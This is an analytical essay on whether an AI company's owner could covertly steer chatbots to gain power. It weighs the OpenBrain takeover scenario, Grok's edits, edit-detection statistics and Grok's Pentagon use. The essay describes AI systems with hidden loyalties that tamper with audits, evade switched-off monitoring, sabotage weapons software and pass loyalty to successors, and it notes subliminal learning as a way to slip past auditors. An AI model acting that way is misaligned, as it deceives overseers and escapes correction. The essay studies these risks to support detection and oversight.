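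In the OpenBrain scenario, set mostly in 2027 and 2028, the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He doesn't dare ask an engineer for help, so he turns to a copy of the company's own AI that never refuses a request and keeps no records. He pretends to hunt for spies to get a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks, and the monitoring is turned off. Copies of the AI then train the company's next model to serve him while appearing to follow the official spec. That model builds its successor and passes the loyalty on.

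The government sets up an oversight committee and ends the special access of OpenBrain's chief executive, but by then the models already serve him. They help persuade the government to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. When the rivals' chief executives insist on an audit, the models recognise the tests and tamper with them. They also plant weaknesses in software for autonomous weapons and promote flattering stories about him online. He ends up running the country through an elected president, so he never has to use the weapons.

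AI Futures Project says it assumes that companies have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, and that one company is well ahead and has a chief executive who wants power. It admits that the two assumptions about goals fit together badly. This is also a problem for the chief executive, because he can't tell a loyal model from one that is using him and will turn on him later. That might deter a careful person.

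The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over. If that assumption has a 70% chance of being true, the range falls to between 1.4% and 14%. The figures also cover methods that involve no hidden loyalty, so they don't measure the danger from quiet changes alone. The team thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent a chief executive from taking over, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing harmful goals of their own.

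Small disagreements about each premise make a large difference to the conclusion. If each p below is the probability of a premise when the ones before it are true, then:

P(all five) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each premise has a 90% probability, the combined probability is 59%. At 60% each it is about 8%, and at 30% each it is about 0.2%. Two people who accept the same reasoning could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 200.

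Heads of AI companies take some of these premises seriously. Sam Altman fears AI systems becoming "so ingrained in society" that people must rely on them without understanding them (The Washington Times, 2025). He was describing an accident, but an owner could deliberately exploit the same dependence. Amodei has said that power is concentrating in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

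In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. He writes that companies have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what a takeover requires would be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. He still thinks a company could "brainwash" its users, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance could control such a company.

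In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that firms such as the East India Company once captured the state or took on some of its powers. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. His warning is more credible because it covers his own company, Anthropic, although his example of a good structure is Anthropic's trust.

### Harm without a takeover

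An owner could do lasting damage without seizing power. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, a blog commentary on Grok's July 2025 posts, warns that whoever controls how AI systems learn and respond will control a society's "prevailing narratives". This opinion is not backed by measurements. It is probably too strong for subjects that thousands of journalists cover, but more plausible for subjects that few people check.

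Suppose a chatbot's owner also makes cars, and buyers ask the chatbot whether the brakes are reliable. It mentions an official inquiry, but only after three paragraphs on awards. Some people then buy a car they would otherwise have avoided. A student and a reporter may also use the summary, and what they write may turn up in later searches or in the next model's training data. The distortion could then outlast the owner's edit to the chatbot, much as the "MechaHitler" joke returned to Grok through the web.

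An owner has as much reason to change an AI's answers for money as for politics. AI Futures Project imagines a sad user asking ChatGPT for reassurance and ChatGPT mentioning a particular brand of antidepressant. It doesn't expect OpenAI to do anything so blatant, but a milder version would be much harder to notice.

The owner's influence on staff may matter as much as any direct edit. Employees choose training examples, write guidelines for scoring answers and decide which reported problems to fix. If they know what annoys the owner, they can avoid trouble by leaving certain questions out of this work. After enough of these choices, the model's answers about him become gentle although nobody asked for that, and a change log would show only a series of reasonable decisions.

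xAI's account of its February 2025 edit is the best evidence for this, since it describes an employee who tried to help by shielding Musk without asking anyone. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, and there seems to be no published study of self-censorship inside AI companies. AI Futures Project also considers a spec that is vague about whom the model finally serves. The staff who notice might be loyal to the chief executive, or might feel they have no power to object.

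### Caught edits and uncaught ones

Sceptics can point out that the best-known edits to Grok were clumsy and that users exposed them within hours or days. Musk has voting control, a motive and his own social network. They can argue that if subtle steering were easy, someone with his advantages should have managed it.

But crude edits are the ones people notice, so the known cases say little about any others. Suppose a company makes n subtle edits, and outsiders have a probability d of noticing each one. The probability that they notice none is:

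(1 − d)ⁿ

If an owner had made five edits and each independently had a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering none would be 59%, so a lack of discoveries would be unsurprising. If each had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering none would be only 3%, and a lack of discoveries would be fairly good evidence against five such edits.

A lack of discovered edits doesn't show that hidden ones exist, because a company that had made none would also have none to discover. Anyone who treats the lack of discoveries as a sign of concealment holds a belief that nothing could disprove. The suspicion needs separate evidence. The unexplained steps that Cen and colleagues recorded in 2024 provide a little, though they are evidence of opportunity, not of political intent.

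Researchers could estimate d instead of arguing about it. An independent laboratory could plant subtle edits in a test system and have outside teams look for them without knowing when or where they were made. For real systems, two teams could search separately and compare their lists, as ecologists do when they estimate a fish population from two catches:

total changes ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

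If team A finds six changes, team B finds five and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is ten. Together the teams have found eight, so about two remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same subtle changes.

### Switching to another system

Users who dislike a chatbot can switch to a rival, and several are free. AI Futures Project cites search engines as a precedent. It says that ideas Google censored, such as the theory that Covid came from a laboratory, were once at a severe disadvantage. People then grew wary of giving one company so much control over information, and Google relaxed its policies.

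However, switching systems helps only after people notice something wrong, and many people don't choose their system. They use whatever their employer has bought or their messaging app includes. Competition would protect them better if rival companies and journalists regularly compared the systems' answers and published the differences.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think deep dependence on AI is a long way off. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. They believe most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. If diffusion is slow, courts, legislatures and competitors will have time to respond to an abusive owner.

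Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about owners, though. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. The OpenBrain scenario supports this warning, because the chief executive wins partly by getting the government to merge his rivals' projects into his own. People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can therefore agree that a single national project would be dangerous.

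### Models that resist their owners

Training data can also make it hard for an owner to change a model's general politics, which may be why Grok still seemed left-leaning to Americans after the July 2025 edits. But such a model may still follow a narrow rule about one person or company.

The resistance may also weaken as training improves. Companies have good commercial and safety reasons to want models that do what their developers intend, but a method that makes a model reliably honest might also make it reliably loyal. AI Futures Project mentions research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. The effect requires both models to share a base model, and it is unclear whether it could transmit anything as complicated as loyalty. If it could, an auditor might read all the training data and find nothing suspicious.

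### Whether persuasion could decide anything

Several researchers think fears about AI and elections are overblown. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that traditional influences overshadowed generative AI in the 2024 elections, and that mass persuasion is hard for anyone. Their shorter Reuters Institute article, *Generative AI and elections*, concludes that generative AI won't upend democracy anytime soon.

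Other reviews of that year agree. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 pieces of AI-made political content and found little support for the idea that AI was destabilising elections, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn’t Destabilizing Elections*. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the "death of truth" many had feared did not happen, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results.

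These findings are strong evidence against the panic of 2024, but most of them concern fakes, such as the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Fakes have to reach people who didn't ask for them and overcome their doubts, while an altered chatbot answers people who wanted its help. Fewer of those people were asking about politics in 2024. But Simon and Altay's point about mass persuasion still applies to an owner who alters a chatbot.

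Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than people at persuasion, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay of the same name. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, predicts that evidence will prove them wrong. The 2026 experiment in which AI models out-argued elite debaters counts against their prediction. But the models' advantage came mostly from writing more, and the essay's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than changing their opinion on a policy.

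Even a very persuasive system might not win power for its owner. In the online discussion of the OpenBrain scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter doubted that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of a takeover by more than ten, which would raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to only about 1 to 100. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess. Kastner, a contributor to AI Futures Project, replied that a superintelligent system could send each person different nudges across the internet, and that together these could be very powerful.

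Nobody can test Kastner's claim on a superintelligence, and current experiments cover conversations of a few minutes. Amodei makes a similar prediction about a personal AI agent that learns about its user over years. He extrapolates from reports of "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", but people with those experiences may be unusually easy to influence. An experiment that randomly assigned people to slanted or neutral assistants for a year would be much better evidence.

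Sceptics of the risk compare AI owners to media owners of the past. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's main private television channels when he first became prime minister in 1994, and Italian voters still defeated his coalition in 1996 and 2006. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about influence, since he led the government three times. The comparison is also limited because Italians knew who owned the channels and could all watch the same programmes he was accused of slanting.

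The Stanford paper *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025) argues that panic about AI has harmed democracy more than AI-made images have. Fear could lead voters to dismiss true information, or lead governments to restrict lawful speech. That is a good reason to avoid bans on political answers, but not to avoid keeping records of changes, because such records restrict nobody's speech.

### When an owner may correct a bias

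Musk can reply that he is correcting a bias. He has accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, as Fortune reported in 2025. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, most respondents saw a left-leaning slant in most models, which gives him some support. Every company has to choose training material and rules for scoring answers. It isn't obvious why an owner who changes those choices does anything worse than the staff who first made them.

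This defence is sound when the correction is open and general. Suppose an owner believes that his chatbot underrates the costs of immigration. He publishes the questions that convinced him, has people from several political parties score the answers, adjusts the training and publishes the new scores. Critics may think he is wrong, but they can check his work, and customers can leave. He has made the decision alone, as a newspaper proprietor might, but he has not deceived his users.

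An owner can't defend an edit as a correction if he hides it, because users can't object to a change they don't know about or allow for it in the answers they read. The defence also fails when a rule only protects the owner's reputation. The same standard applies to companies with other politics. Google's wish for Gemini's pictures to represent all groups was defensible, but telling the model to conceal the instruction was not.

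Surveys of readers are a reasonable guide to an answer's tone and emphasis but a poor guide to its facts. If most readers believe something false, an accurate answer will seem biased to them, and changing it to please them would make it worse. When a company changes a factual answer, it should show the evidence that led to the change.

An owner's claim also weakens as people lose alternatives. An openly conservative or liberal chatbot does little harm in a market with six others. If one system supplied most people's news, or an agency required its staff to use it, honest labelling would no longer be enough, because people couldn't respond to the label by choosing another system.

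### Grok in the American government

Part of the extension premise can now be tested because the United States government has begun to use Grok. In July 2025, about a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each award was capped at $200 million.

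On 12 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX's headquarters that the military would add Grok to its networks, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* (2026). At the time, several governments were taking action over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. In February xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose in classified systems, which handle sensitive intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to an Axios report summarised in Anews' *Pentagon, Musk’s xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

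In September the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which had started with Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Grok, which one man controls, went from a first Pentagon award to the military's internal platform in about 14 months, despite two scandals. This supports the extension premise with respect to access, and suggests that access can spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion might imply. But the 3 million workers given access to these tools don't necessarily depend on them.

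It is less clear that Musk could control the military's copy of Grok. The chatbot will have access to military intelligence, but the classified version would run locally and the deal wouldn't give Musk or xAI access to sensitive data, according to BGR's *One Of The World's Most Unhinged AI Chatbots Will Soon Have Access*. Editing the public chatbot's prompt presumably wouldn't affect this copy, so Musk would lose his quickest way to change its answers. The copy would still contain anything trained into the model's parameters, including any hidden loyalty. The journalists and researchers who have exposed the public Grok's faults also couldn't test the local copy, so the military would have to find any slant itself.

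The Pentagon is well placed to detect quiet changes to an AI system because officials can put the same question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and investigate when only one gives an odd answer. Much of the work also seems closer to office work than to command decisions. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reports that the military expects "immediate productivity gains" from Grok for Government. Classified use is more worrying, but there is no public evidence that Grok makes military decisions or that Musk has altered its advice to the government.

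In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and officials considered labelling the company a supply chain risk. Until February, Claude was the only AI system available in the classified networks. Officials admitted that replacing it would be technically difficult, which gave Anthropic some leverage, but they still turned to other suppliers. Amodei ranks governments as a greater danger than companies, and the dispute fits that ranking better than it fits the idea that a company's head controls the state.

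It also suggests a danger that the five premises leave out. xAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. If an owner and a government want the same thing, neither has a reason to check the other, and the owner doesn't need a secret loyalty to get his way.

The extension premise also applies to AI development, where there is less reason for reassurance. According to Amodei, AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A disloyal model that worked on its successor could try to give it the same loyalties, as in the OpenBrain scenario. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would become easier if people stopped reviewing the code that trains new models.

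### Facts that would change the estimate

People on different sides of this argument could agree in advance on what would change their minds:

| Question | Catastrophe becomes more likely if | It becomes less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect subtle edits? | Test edits mostly go unnoticed | Independent teams find most of them |
| How close are rival companies? | One is many months ahead, or a government merges them | Several stay close and compare answers |
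| How many people must cooperate? | An owner can retrain a model with unmonitored AI systems | Staff outside his control must approve |
| Do small effects accumulate? | A year of use shifts opinions far more than one conversation | The effects fade or level off |
| Who controls the government's copies? | Agencies install the owner's updates untested | Agencies test each version against rivals' models |

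The moderate case depends on whether chatbots treat their owners more kindly than comparable people, and on whether staff avoid subjects that might annoy the owner. Researchers can already test how chatbots treat their owners. To learn what staff have avoided, someone would have to interview them without the owner being able to find out what they said.
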